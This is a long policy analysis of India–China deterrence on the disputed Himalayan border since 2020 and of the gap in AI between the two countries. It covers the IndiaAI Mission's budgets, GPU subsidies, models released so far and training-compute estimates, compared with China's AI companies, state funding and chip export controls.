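# India–China AI competition and deterrence on the Himalayan border

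## The border dispute and deterrence between India and China since 2020

India and China are neighbours with nuclear weapons and no agreed border. They fought a short war over the border in 1962, which China won, and since 2020 each has kept tens of thousands of soldiers in the high Himalaya facing the other. China also has one of the world's two leading AI industries, while India's is far smaller and relies on foreign chips and models. This lead might make it easier for China to put pressure on India at the border, or might give it less need to. It might also make no difference, because of the terrain and both sides' nuclear weapons. So far, peace on the border has been kept or disturbed mostly by roads, patrols, rockets and meetings between generals rather than by AI.

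### The line and why patrols collide

India and China both call the line between the territory each holds the Line of Actual Control (LAC). No treaty defines the LAC, and nobody has marked it on the ground. The Wire (2026), an Indian news site, describes it as an approximation of where each side's effective or perceived control lies along some 3,500 km of frontier.

Officials divide it into three sectors. The western sector is Ladakh, a high cold desert where China holds the Aksai Chin plateau and India claims it. The middle sector runs along the Indian states of Himachal Pradesh and Uttarakhand and causes the least trouble. The eastern sector is mainly Arunachal Pradesh, which India governs as a state and which China claims as part of Tibet, under the name Zangnan. (Sikkim, a small state between the middle and eastern sectors, sometimes counts as a sector of its own.)

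*Stabilizing the Border*, by the former Indian foreign secretary Vijay Gokhale (2023), traces how the line stayed vague. China bases its version on what it calls the LAC of 7 November 1959. The map of that line it showed to other governments in 1962 was not to scale and came with no detailed description. India rejected the line in 1959 and again in 1962. In the early 1990s both countries wanted a quiet border, so they agreed in 1993 that their armies would keep the peace along the LAC without either government accepting the other's view of where it ran. Agreements in 1996, 2005 and 2013 added rules, including a ban on very large exercises near the line, fixed places for officers to meet, and a procedure for patrols that run into each other.

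The 1996 agreement also provided for an exchange of maps, so that each side would at least know where the other placed the Line of Actual Control. The two sides exchanged maps of the middle sector but failed to do the same for the western sector. They suspended the work in the spring of 2003 and never resumed it.

Each army patrols up to the line as its own government sees it, so where the two versions overlap, both armies patrol land that each considers its own. For twenty years, the procedure for chance meetings between patrols prevented a major standoff. From 2013, incidents grew in number and scale. Gokhale, an Indian diplomat, attributes this to China. He says that after about 2007 it sent patrols further forward and built roads good enough for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to physically block Indian patrols from places they used to reach. Beijing also objects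 to Indian construction near the line. In *India and China Hold the Line*, Deshpande (2026) dismisses this complaint as typical of a government that expects its own interests to come first.

### From Galwan to the 2024 disengagement

In the spring of 2020, China moved large forces up to the Line of Actual Control, the de facto border, in eastern Ladakh, and India sent its own to face them. On the night of 15 June, soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan valley. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four deaths. These were the first deaths in a clash on this border since 1975. India reinforced the border and began to restrict Chinese technology, starting with a ban on TikTok and dozens of other apps.

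Separating the troops took more than four years of talks. By July 2023 they had disengaged in five areas of Ladakh, including Galwan and the banks of the Pangong lake. An agreement in October 2024 covered the remaining two areas, Depsang and Demchok. According to Sameer Lalwani's testimony to a US congressional commission, *The Evolving China-India Military Balance* (2026), both armies appear to have withdrawn from these two areas and taken down their tents and sheds. They also agreed to coordinate patrols, and India regained access to at least some of the points it had lost in 2020. Disengagement in the five earlier areas required buffer zones on land that India considers its own, and Indian patrols still cannot enter them.

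India had hoped that both sides would first disengage, pulling troops back a few kilometres from the face-off points, then de-escalate by withdrawing the larger forces massed behind those points, and finally send the extra troops home, returning to roughly the numbers of early 2020. Only the disengagement happened. A year after the agreement, Indian officials described the rest as "still nowhere on the horizon", and Lalwani found both armies at roughly the strength they had before the agreement.

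The best explanation for this is geography. Chinese troops live on the Tibetan plateau, are used to the altitude and have roads and railways behind them, while Indian troops have to climb to reach the border. If both armies withdrew the same distance, the Chinese could return first, so an equal withdrawal would leave India less secure even if both governments were sincere. The negotiators of the 1990s understood this, and the 1996 agreement said that any ceilings on troops would have to allow for terrain, roads and the time each side needed to bring forces in. But the two governments never settled what "mutual and equal security" meant, and Gokhale finds no sign of serious talks on force cuts after 1998. Ten months before the Depsang agreement, he warned that sending the troops home might prove impossible without political trust.

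Lalwani also offers a less charitable reading, that China may find the standoff useful because a costly deployment in harsh terrain takes Indian money and attention that might otherwise go to the navy. As evidence, he notes that Chinese construction near the border sped up after the disengagement, when a real thaw should have slowed it. But China's army may instead have sped up construction because it doubts the thaw will last.

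### Talks and face-offs in 2025 and 2026

Since the disengagement, diplomacy has moved faster than anything on the ground. The main channel is between the two countries' Special Representatives, a post that dates from 2003. They are Ajit Doval, India's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister. They reached a ten-point consensus in Delhi in August 2025, according to China Daily's *10-point consensus reached during China-India boundary meeting* (2025). The two sides agreed to start regular meetings of generals in the eastern and middle sectors, as already existed in the western one, and to explore an "early harvest", which might settle the easier stretches of the boundary before the rest.

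*India, China hold first eastern-sector Corps Commander talks over two days* (Rana, 2026) reports that the confrontation moved east in late July 2026, when Indian and Chinese patrols faced off near Taksing, in the Upper Subansiri district of Arunachal Pradesh, and that Chinese troops returned in early August. Residents had noticed Chinese soldiers and graffiti since July. One friction point, the Maja border post, is among 27 places that India recently standardised on its official maps. Deshpande suspects that the maps gave China a reason to test India there, though Chinese officials have not said so.

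Doval and Wang met again in Beijing on 25 August, soon after the face-offs. This time the two governments agreed on a single text, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released as *Eight Points of Outcomes and Consensus for the 25th Round of Talks* (2026). According to The Wire, it was their first high-level joint statement in a decade. The two sides promised to add two meeting points for generals and two military hotlines, in the eastern and middle sectors. Even after 23 years of talks through this channel, their promise about the boundary is much vaguer. An expert group will work towards an "early and substantial harvest", but the text doesn't define the phrase or say which stretches of the boundary it covers, and the group must first agree on its own terms of reference.

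On 6 September, corps commanders from the two armies held their first meeting at that level in the eastern sector, at Wacha on the Indian side. They met again the next day at Damai on the Chinese side. Lieutenant General Girish Kalia, whose III Corps is responsible for eastern Arunachal, reportedly led the Indian delegation. Less than a week later, Xi Jinping visited India for the first time since 2019 to attend a summit in Delhi of the BRICS group of emerging economies. According to the Indian account quoted in *Xi's India return signals thaw in ties* (Raj, 2026), he and Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke of a "fair, reasonable, and mutually acceptable" settlement of the boundary. The visit was more significant than this wording, which is standard.

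The calm lasted about six weeks. On 22 October Shatrujeet Kapur, the outgoing chief of the Indo-Tibetan Border Police, which guards much of the Indian side of the frontier, told his personnel that a face-off was still going on at several places in Arunachal Pradesh. The opposition accused Modi of hiding it. India's foreign ministry replied the next day without giving details of the face-off, saying that the border "gets disturbed from time to time when Chinese forces diverge from established patrolling patterns" (Jacob, 2026, *India says Chinese deviation from established patrolling patterns disturbs LAC situation*). On 26 October a Chinese spokesman replied that China had "consistently and strictly" kept to the agreements and was conducting "routine patrols", according to Free Press Journal's *China Responds To Reports Of India-China Border Face-Offs In Arunachal Pradesh* (2026).

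These statements contradict each other less than they seem to. China may consider a patrol up to its version of the line routine, while India considers the same patrol a breach of the pattern. Without maps that both sides have seen, there is no neutral way to determine who is right about Taksing.

Indian and Chinese generals resumed talks on 8 November and met for nearly ten days. *India, China wrap up second round of military talks on Arunachal border* (Bishnu J) reported on 22 November that they had discussed how troops should behave when they meet and how to keep lines of communication open, but that it was unclear whether any of it would take effect before winter. An unnamed source quoted in *India-China Military Talks Focus On Arunachal Tensions* (Bhattacharjya, 2026) said that "de-escalation was visible" on the ground. The same article describes a heavy deployment of Indian troops,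 so any de-escalation was only a cooling of tempers. India's foreign ministry confirmed the talks on 25 November. The next day, a Chinese military spokesman called the border "generally stable" and repeated China's claim that Arunachal Pradesh is Chinese territory (Varma, 2026, *Situation along India border stable*).

### What each side can threaten

Deterrence means persuading an opponent that an attack is not worth making. Deterrence by denial makes an attack likely to fail, for example by stationing enough soldiers on a ridge that nobody can take it without heavy losses. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, which can fall on targets far from the ridge. India's reinforcement of Ladakh since 2020 is mostly deterrence by denial, as is Gokhale's advice to hold the line in strength and keep reserves in the rear.

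The number of soldiers involved depends on which ones are counted. Lalwani counts troops added along the disputed border since April 2020, and gives up to 60,000 for India (over 60,000 in another passage) and perhaps 20,000 for China. Gokhale counts all troops present in the western sector alone, and gives more than 50,000 on each side as of late 2023. The two sets of figures are compatible because they measure different things. Lalwani's figures make India look like the side massing troops, and in a sense it is, because its roads are worse than China's and it has to keep more soldiers permanently in place in case others can't get there in time.

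China's advantage lies more in firepower. Lalwani, drawing on Pentagon reports, says the PLA's Western Theater Command, which faces India, had four missile brigades in 2020 and nine in 2025. The PLA as a whole grew from 29 missile brigades to 47 in those years. Most of the new brigades went elsewhere, but the western share still rose from about a seventh to nearly a fifth. Conventional missiles from this force can reach Indian airbases, industry and cities. India has no conventional force that can respond in kind, so only China can threaten this form of punishment. Closer to the front, Chinese rocket artillery can hit targets 300 to 500 km away, compared with a maximum of 75 km for the Indian systems in service when Lalwani testified.

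Air power along the border is more even than the location of China's bases would suggest. China has built or improved 16 airfields and other dual-use sites in Tibet, half of them close to the contested border. But the thin air at high altitude makes jet engines slower to start, and fighters taking off from Tibet must carry fewer weapons or less fuel than they could from sea level. Bases very near the border reduce this problem, because a short flight needs less fuel and leaves more weight for weapons. China has built 36 hardened aircraft shelters at one of these bases, Lhunze. B.S. Dhanoa, a former head of the Indian Air Force, regards such shelters as a sign of preparation for war, since parked aircraft had been China's main weakness in Tibet.

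Lalwani once played in a war game of a large India–China conflict that lasted several days. The Chinese team wrecked roads, airfields and tunnels with missiles and rockets, cut Indian sorties in the region by more than half and took territory beyond the disputed area, and the Indian team could not counter it. This is weak evidence, because it was one game and the outcome of a war game depends heavily on its designers' assumptions. By contrast, an analyst whom Bhattacharjya cites thinks that India has the military advantage in the terrain around Arunachal Pradesh today, and Deshpande points to its dense forest, deep gorges and remote passes, where numbers matter less. These views can partly be reconciled, because an army may be able to hold a particular ridge and still lose the road behind it. The whole north-east depends on one such route, the Siliguri corridor, a strip of land about 22 km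 wide that connects it to the rest of India.

Both countries back their conventional forces with nuclear weapons, of which China has several times as many as India. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. India's 2003 doctrine also rules out first use, but it keeps the option of nuclear retaliation for a major chemical or biological attack.

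Nuclear weapons may have helped prevent a second war like that of 1962, but they haven't stopped smaller confrontations. Lalwani lists Doklam in 2017, Galwan in 2020 and Yangtse in 2022 as cases in which the PLA tried to change the situation on the ground without starting a war. He says most Indian analysts and officials think this is as bad as it will get, but he is less sure. His main worry is the succession to the Dalai Lama, the Tibetan Buddhist leader, who lives in India. China might name one successor while Tibetan exiles recognise another on Indian soil, and Beijing might treat that as a challenge to its rule. Or protests by Tibetans might lead one army to mobilise as a precaution and the other to mistake this for an attack. The second scenario depends on how each side interprets the other's actions and requires no aggressor, so better sensors and software could plausibly make it more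 or less likely.

### Two different gaps in AI

When Kapur spoke about the face-offs in October, he also said, in a comment that drew less attention, that India would not be able to match China's conventional strength and would do best to develop options like drones. Many people who want India to invest in military AI reason similarly. Whether their reasoning holds depends on what being behind in AI means, which requires defining a few terms.

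Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. They measure it in chips, hours of chip time or arithmetic operations. Most of it comes from GPUs, chips first designed for computer graphics that also suit the mathematics of AI. With enough compute, a developer can train a foundation model, a large model that learns from a wide range of data and that others can adapt to many tasks, from answering questions to sorting satellite images. Some developers keep their models private and sell access to them. Others release open-weight models by publishing the parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model without permission.

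The development gap between India and China is the difference in their ability to build advanced AI, including their compute, researchers, funding and the quality of their models. The military adoption gap is the difference in the AI their armed forces have in service. Many writers on the subject treat the first as if it were the second, but China could have better models without its brigades in Tibet being better informed.

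An army can lag far behind its own country's AI laboratories because it buys slowly, keeps its data in separate systems or doesn't trust the software. An army whose country has no leading laboratory can still adapt an open-weight model from abroad, buy drones, or put cameras on a mountain pass with software that distinguishes people from yaks. These uses require radios that work in the cold and someone who will act on the alerts, but not a record-breaking training run.

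The two gaps are still connected. A country with plenty of chips and engineers at home can fix its army's software faster and without anyone's permission, which matters a great deal if the supplier of the chips or the model is a possible opponent. But evidence about one gap is weak evidence about the other. Lalwani, for instance, credits the PLA's forces in the field with better command networks, surveillance and electronic warfare than India's, but he doesn't say how much of the lead, if any, comes from AI.

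## What the IndiaAI Mission pays for and has produced

India's main public effort to narrow the development gap is the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the cabinet approved on 7 March 2024. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology runs it through an agency called IndiaAI, with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (a crore is ten million), about $1.25 billion at the exchange rate of the time. The programme is civilian, and none of its seven parts is for the armed forces. *India AI Mission* (2026), by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, describes the models it funds mostly as a way for citizens to use public services in their own languages. Still, if the Indian state ever wants advanced AI of its own for the border, the programme's chips, models and engineers are among the first resources it could use.

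### Seven budgets and very little spending

The ministry listed the budget for each part of the mission in *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament.

| Part | What it is for | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Cheap access to AI chips | 4,563 | 44% |
| Innovation Centre | Indian foundation models | 1,971 | 19% |
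| Startup Financing | Money for AI start-ups, from first idea to growth | 1,943 | 19% |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships, and teaching labs in smaller cities | 883 | 9% |
| Application Development | AI tools for health, farming, government and the like | 689 | 7% |
| Datasets Platform | A public library of data and models | 200 | 2% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Work on bias, privacy and auditing | 20 | 0.2% |
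| Overheads and contingency | Running the programme | 103 | 1% |

Chips and models together receive 63% of the IndiaAI Mission's funding. Safety receives about a fifth as much as overheads, as the essay site veda.ng points out.

These are ceilings for five years, and the Mission's spending is far below them. For its first financial year, which ended in March 2025, the government budgeted ₹552 crore and then cut this to ₹173 crore, according to Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*. The Mission spent ₹19 crore. For the second year, the government budgeted ₹2,000 crore and cut it to ₹800 crore. Das (2026) reported in *Finance ministry cuts MeitY allocation by 17% for FY27 amid underspending* that the Mission had spent about ₹257 crore with two weeks of that year left. The budget for the third year, which runs to March 2027, is ₹1,000 crore. Even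 if the Mission spent the full ₹800 crore in its second year and spends the full ₹1,000 crore in its third, its total after three of its five years will be about ₹1,820 crore, less than 18% of what the cabinet approved.

The ministry told a parliamentary committee that the finance ministry had trimmed its 2026–27 budget because several schemes, including the Mission, had spent too little in the first half of the previous year.

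Some accounts give much larger sums, but these are promises rather than payments. Takshashila wrote in early February 2026 that the Mission had disbursed over ₹1,100 crore in compute subsidies. It can't have paid that much, because by 9 February IndiaAI had received only ₹401 crore from the government for all purposes, according to a parliamentary annex that veda.ng cites. IndiaAI's web page *Number of Our Users* describes its running total, which was ₹1,326 crore in May 2026, as subsidy "allocated". According to Takshashila's breakdown, more than 85% of the promised subsidy was for companies and universities building Indian generative models.

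Spending is low partly because of how the Mission provides chips. The government pays part of the cost of the hours that approved users use, rather than buying the chips itself. It therefore spends little or nothing on idle chips, and less overall when there are few users.

### How a start-up gets a chip

The process starts with a tender. IndiaAI invited cloud companies to bid in August 2024, and 19 of them had done so when bidding closed that November. Each bidder lists the types of chip it can supply and its hourly price for each. Officials call the lowest bid for a type the L1 price. Companies that qualify join a list of approved providers, a step known in Indian officialese as empanelment, and then install the chips at their own expense. By October 2026 there were 14 such companies, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU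 bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). (A minister had told parliament in August that there were 15.)

Start-ups, small firms, academics, students and government bodies can then apply to IndiaAI for time on the chips. If the agency approves a project, it normally pays about 40% of the provider's price and the user pays the rest.

The average lowest-bid (L1) price over the first three rounds of bidding was nearly ₹115 per GPU-hour. A 40% subsidy brings that down to ₹69, close to the ₹65 that the government advertises. *Democratising AI in India* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau (PIB), puts ₹65 at nearly a third of the global average cost. But ₹65 is an average over very different chips. In the price list in PIB's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), an hour on Nvidia's L4, a small chip better suited to running models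 than to training large ones, costs ₹45 before the subsidy. An hour on an H100, the chip most often used for training in the Mission's pool, costs ₹153, and an hour on the newer B200 costs ₹323. With 40% off, a start-up would pay about ₹27, ₹92 and ₹194 respectively, so the ₹65 average understates the hourly price of the chips needed to train a serious model.

The terms for companies building foundation models are less clear. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* relays a report that the state pays all their compute costs and that the 40% rate applies only to other work. But the same article says Sarvam, the start-up with the largest allocation at the time, received a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore on a project costing ₹246.71 crore, which is almost exactly 40%. According to press reports collected by veda.ng, the state provided this money through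 debentures rather than a simple grant. These are a kind of loan that, according to the reports, must convert into shares and could leave the government owning 1–2% of the company.

Under these rules the providers carried most of the risk that too few users would turn up. India has few advanced chips by international standards, but demand has still fallen short of supply. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard in October 2026. The government now plans to encourage the providers to sell their spare capacity at commercial rates to customers anywhere in the world until Indian demand picks up.

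In the next round, of 10,000 new GPUs, the state will take on much of the risk by buying five years of chip time from the winning bidders and allocating it to applicants as they come. If it buys every hour on all 10,000 chips, the total is 438 million GPU-hours, which would cost about ₹5,000 crore at the average L1 price, more than the Mission's entire compute budget of ₹4,563 crore. Long contracts are cheaper, however. In the 2025 price list, AMD's MI325X falls from ₹169 an hour on demand to ₹86 on a twelve-month contract, and a similar discount would roughly halve the bill. The purchase would finally put the Mission's money to use, but much of it might go to idle chips.

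### Chips onboarded, installed and in use

Ministers most often quote a figure of 38,000 GPUs. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026) gives the exact count that a minister reported to parliament in March 2026. The figure has barely changed since. Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, a government web page last updated in November, still gives "more than 38 thousand". The Mission also lists 1,050 TPUs, Google's equivalent of GPUs.

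All these chips are "onboarded", meaning that a provider has committed to offer them through the scheme but may not have installed them yet. In June 2025, when the first two rounds had brought the approved total to 34,333, providers had installed about 17,300, according to Outlook Business. Two of the ten first-round companies, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, had installed none and pointed out that they had until August. That count is now a year and a half old, and many of the remaining chips have probably been installed since.

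Installed chips can still be idle. According to veda.ng, which cites an Economic Times report on a letter from IndiaAI to the providers, the companies had committed 33,099 GPUs. IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them to users, who were running 7,418, or 22% of the total committed. These figures are second-hand and undated, so they deserve some caution, but they agree with what the official said in October. An Indian politician's claim of 38,000 GPUs could be accurate even if only about 7,000 are in use.

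The pool also has few users for its size. By March 2026 IndiaAI had approved 190 projects, of which 78 came from government bodies, 76 from start-ups and small firms, 27 from established academics, and the rest from students and young researchers. By August it had approved 237 projects, with 9.32 million GPU-hours between them, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

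The figure of 9.32 million GPU-hours almost certainly leaves out some of the compute the Mission has granted. The full pool of 38,231 chips could supply that much in about ten days. Sarvam alone was allocated 4,096 H100s, reportedly for six months, which comes to about 18 million GPU-hours, nearly twice that total. The price is consistent with a six-month allocation, since ₹246.71 crore divided by 18 million hours is about ₹138 an hour, roughly the going rate for an H100.

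The subsidies also suggest that the figure of 9.32 million hours is incomplete. The ₹1,326 crore that IndiaAI had allocated by May would cover the full on-demand price of 87 million H100 hours. The 9.32 million hours most likely cover the ordinary projects and omit some or all of the foundation-model builders, who have most of the subsidy. The government hasn't explained the figure, which is a poor measure of the Mission's total effort.

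In August the government told parliament that it had also ordered an AI system of its own, with a speed of about 1.1 exaFLOPS (1.1 × 10^18 operations a second), for a government data centre in Delhi. If that is the peak speed at the 16-bit precision common in training, the system equals roughly 1,100 H100s. It is small compared with the private pool, but officials would control it directly instead of renting it from a company that also wants to serve foreign customers.

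### The models released so far

The IndiaAI Mission funds models through its Innovation Centre as well as through the compute subsidy. It had received 506 proposals by the end of April 2025. It first chose Sarvam to build an open-source 120-billion-parameter model for government and public services. A month later it added three more companies. Soket AI proposed another 120-billion-parameter model, Gnani AI a 14-billion-parameter voice model, and Gan AI a 70-billion-parameter text-to-speech model.

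There were 12 teams by February 2026, and the government had picked 20 proposals by August. Twelve of the proposals are for large multimodal models, which handle speech or images as well as text, and eight are for small language models. The developers keep the intellectual property.

Sarvam has come closest to its original plan. It has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the larger of which is close to the 120 billion it promised. *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional*, a Business Today article (2026), puts the company's latest private fundraising round, led by the Indian IT firm HCLTech, at $300 million. That is more than six times the total IndiaAI had received from the government by February of that year.

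Other teams have released narrower products. BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has launched multilingual foundation models. Gnani has a speech-to-speech model, and Avataar AI has a video-generation model.

IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) describes two more models released at the start of November 2026. One is Soket's EKA-1, which works in English and the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. Soket designed it for mathematics, code, reasoning and acting as an agent. In 2025 the government expected Soket to serve defence, healthcare and education, but the company's chief executive now describes the model as built for banking, financial services and cybersecurity, presumably because that is where the customers are.

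The second release was ZenteiQ's Dhīr, which comes in versions with 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. Both are small enough to run on a phone without a connection, and can answer questions from documents stored on the device. IANS lists defence among the sectors Dhīr could serve, particularly where connections are poor or the data is sensitive, but names no military customer. At a post high in Arunachal Pradesh, a small model that works without a signal could be more useful than a more capable one in a Mumbai data centre.

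On 26 November the ministry launched Chariot-1, from the start-up Chariot Artificial Intelligence. It consists of a language model and a separate model that speaks English and ten Indian languages. The language model has about 11 billion parameters, of which 4 billion are active for any given piece of text, according to Faisal (2026), in *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages*. Using only part of the network at a time, a design called a mixture of experts, saves computation. Two smaller versions have 1.7 billion and 745 million parameters.

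Chariot seems to have taken Gan AI's place in the Mission. The ministry counts Chariot among the first four teams selected, but those were Sarvam, Soket, Gnani and Gan, and Chariot didn't exist until 2026. If Chariot did replace Gan, the planned 70-billion-parameter speech model has become a much smaller model that handles both text and speech.

The most interesting part of Chariot-1 is how it processes text. Language models process text in tokens, chunks that are often a few letters long. Tokenizing software tends to split English efficiently and Indian scripts badly, so the same sentence can take more tokens, and therefore more computation, in Tamil or Hindi. Many Indian scripts write much the same sounds with different letters.

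Chariot's method, IndicShift, maps 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto 350 shared letters. According to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), Indian text then needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than with OpenAI's tokeniser, and models perform 5–8% better in Indian languages for the same compute. Chariot also trained its three model sizes together, which it reports was 62% faster than training them one by one. These methods are sensible for a country with limited compute because they get more out of each chip.

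There is little evidence of how good the models are. The gains reported for IndicShift concern Chariot's training method. They don't show whether Chariot-1 would beat a Chinese open-weight model of the same size at answering questions in Bengali, which is the comparison an Indian ministry would need to choose between them. Takshashila judged in February 2026 that the leading models for reasoning still came from American and Chinese laboratories. The November releases give little reason to revise that judgement, since most of them are small models for phones, speech or particular industries. They may be good at those jobs, and many Indians would rather speak to a government website than type in English.

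The Mission's smaller budgets have produced datasets, models and tools, though their quality is harder to judge than their number. AIKosh, the Mission's public library, held 7,541 datasets and 273 models in February 2026. By August, the Mission's competitions had led to 62 prototypes, and public bodies had put 20 AI tools into service.

### How large a model the chips could train

Developers use a simple rule to estimate the compute that a training run takes:

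training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. As a token passes through the model, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training then works back through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations. The rule ignores some smaller computations, but it is close enough to compare models that differ by factors of ten. It uses active parameters because a mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its network unused for any one token.

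Chariot-1 has 4 billion active parameters, so training it would take 6 × (4 × 10^9) × 10^12, or 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, per trillion tokens. A run of ten trillion tokens, a number chosen only for illustration, would take 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

To see how much the Mission's chips could supply, one needs a speed for each chip. An H100 can perform nearly 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. In real training it spends much of its time waiting for data or for other chips, and 40% of the peak is a reasonable assumption. That gives 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Multiplying by 3,600 seconds and by the number of GPU-hours produces these totals:

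| Chips and time | GPU-hours | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hours granted to 237 projects by August 2026 | 9.3 million | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Sarvam's 4,096 H100s for six months | 18 million | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| All 38,231 onboarded GPUs for 90 days | 83 million | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. All three totals exceed that threshold, so in theory India could already train such a model, but the first and last totals are generous upper bounds.

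One problem is the mix of chips. In the first round of bidding, about three-quarters of the GPUs were H100s or their close relative, the H200. But the pool also includes chips from AMD, Intel and Amazon, which need different software, and small Nvidia chips that are far slower than the calculation assumes. (The B200 is faster, which makes up for some of this.)

The larger problem is that the chips are at different sites and belong to 14 different companies. In a big training run, thousands of GPUs have to exchange results every few seconds or faster, which requires very fast cables between them. Chips at separate sites are much harder to use this way over ordinary connections, so the companies' combined GPU count overstates the computing power available for a single large training run.

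The 9.3 million hours are also spread over 237 projects, an average of about 39,000 hours, or 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, each. That is enough to train a model with Chariot-1's active parameters on about 2.4 trillion tokens, if nothing goes wrong and no time is spent on tests. Many of the projects surely won't train a model from scratch. The 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore the most these hours could yield, but it is not an upper limit on the compute the Mission has allocated, as Sarvam's allocation shows.

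Sarvam's total is the most realistic of the three, because the company's chips are all one type and come from one provider, Yotta. It too would be smaller after accounting for experiments, failed runs and training two models instead of one.

The models need little computing power compared with these totals. The hypothetical ten-trillion-token run for Chariot-1 would take less than two days on 4,096 H100s. Even if Sarvam's largest model used all 105 billion parameters for every token, training it on ten trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what its six-month allocation could supply. So a shortage of chips probably isn't why most of the Mission's models are small. Some developers want small models because their users have cheap phones. Others may lack the data, the staff or the money to pay their 60% of the bill. A company that wanted to go well beyond Sarvam would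 need many more than 4,096 matching chips in one place, but the Mission has spent two years collecting chips across many sites.

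## China's AI sector and the size of the gap

A company with 4,096 subsidised H100s is a very large user of chips by Indian standards. At least half a dozen Chinese companies are training bigger models than any Indian company is, with more funding and increasingly on Chinese chips. The gap between the two countries is very wide in electricity and state funding but surprisingly narrow in new start-ups. Someone who only wants to use a good model can close the gap by downloading one, provided they have the hardware to run it.

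### Who builds China's models

Alibaba is the most productive of China's large companies. It made its money in online shopping, runs one of China's biggest cloud businesses and makes the Qwen family of models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics, Alibaba released 11 notable models in 2025, behind only OpenAI with 19 and Google with 12. ByteDance, which created TikTok, released three.

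Some of the younger, independent laboratories now matter as much as the giants. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, became famous in January 2025 with a reasoning model that came close to the American ones and was cheap to run. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 27 times as many as Sarvam's largest model. By late November, Moonshot had also published the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026).

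New competitors keep entering China's AI sector. The latest three are the phone maker Xiaomi, the food delivery company Meituan and the games company miHoYo. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares their entry to Apple, DoorDash and Epic Games all deciding to train their own language models.

In October 2026, DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with backing from the internet giant Tencent (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). That is about 40 times Sarvam's latest round.

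Estimates of how far Chinese AI companies trail American ones vary by test. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, and never less than four. At the end of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145 on this index, compared with 152 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026), which summarises Stanford's figures, reports that the top American model led by only 2.7 percentage points in March 2026.

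Kimi K3 may have narrowed the gap further. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that an independent testing firm ranked it third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, and Fable 5 on 12. The independent ranking is better evidence because companies choose which benchmarks they publish.

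### What the Chinese state does

Beijing's AI plans focus mostly on applying the technology. Kyle Chan testified to a US House committee on competition with China that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that makes factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices more productive, and were not aiming for artificial general intelligence. The 2017 national plan set this course and the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The newer "AI Plus" initiative promotes the use of AI in particular industries. Chan also said that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI.

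Much of the money in China's AI sector comes through government guidance funds. A ministry, province or city starts a fund, other investors add to it, and its managers buy shares in companies that fit the state's priorities and might also make a profit. These funds invested an estimated $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies, according to Stanford HAI. In March 2025 China announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies.

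The $184 billion averages $7.7 billion a year over 24 years. The IndiaAI Mission's budget averages $0.25 billion a year, about a thirtieth as much, and the Mission has spent only a small part of it. The comparison is rough, because officials picking companies can waste a great deal of money and many of the firms counted as AI companies surely do other things as well. But India would have to be extraordinarily efficient to make up for a thirtyfold difference.

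### Chips under export controls

China's weak point is making chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, including Nvidia's, and the United States has used its influence over this supply chain against China. In October 2022 it banned sales to China of the best AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 that exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The United States banned the H800 in October 2023. In 2025 it first blocked and then allowed sales of a weaker chip, the H20, and that December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200.

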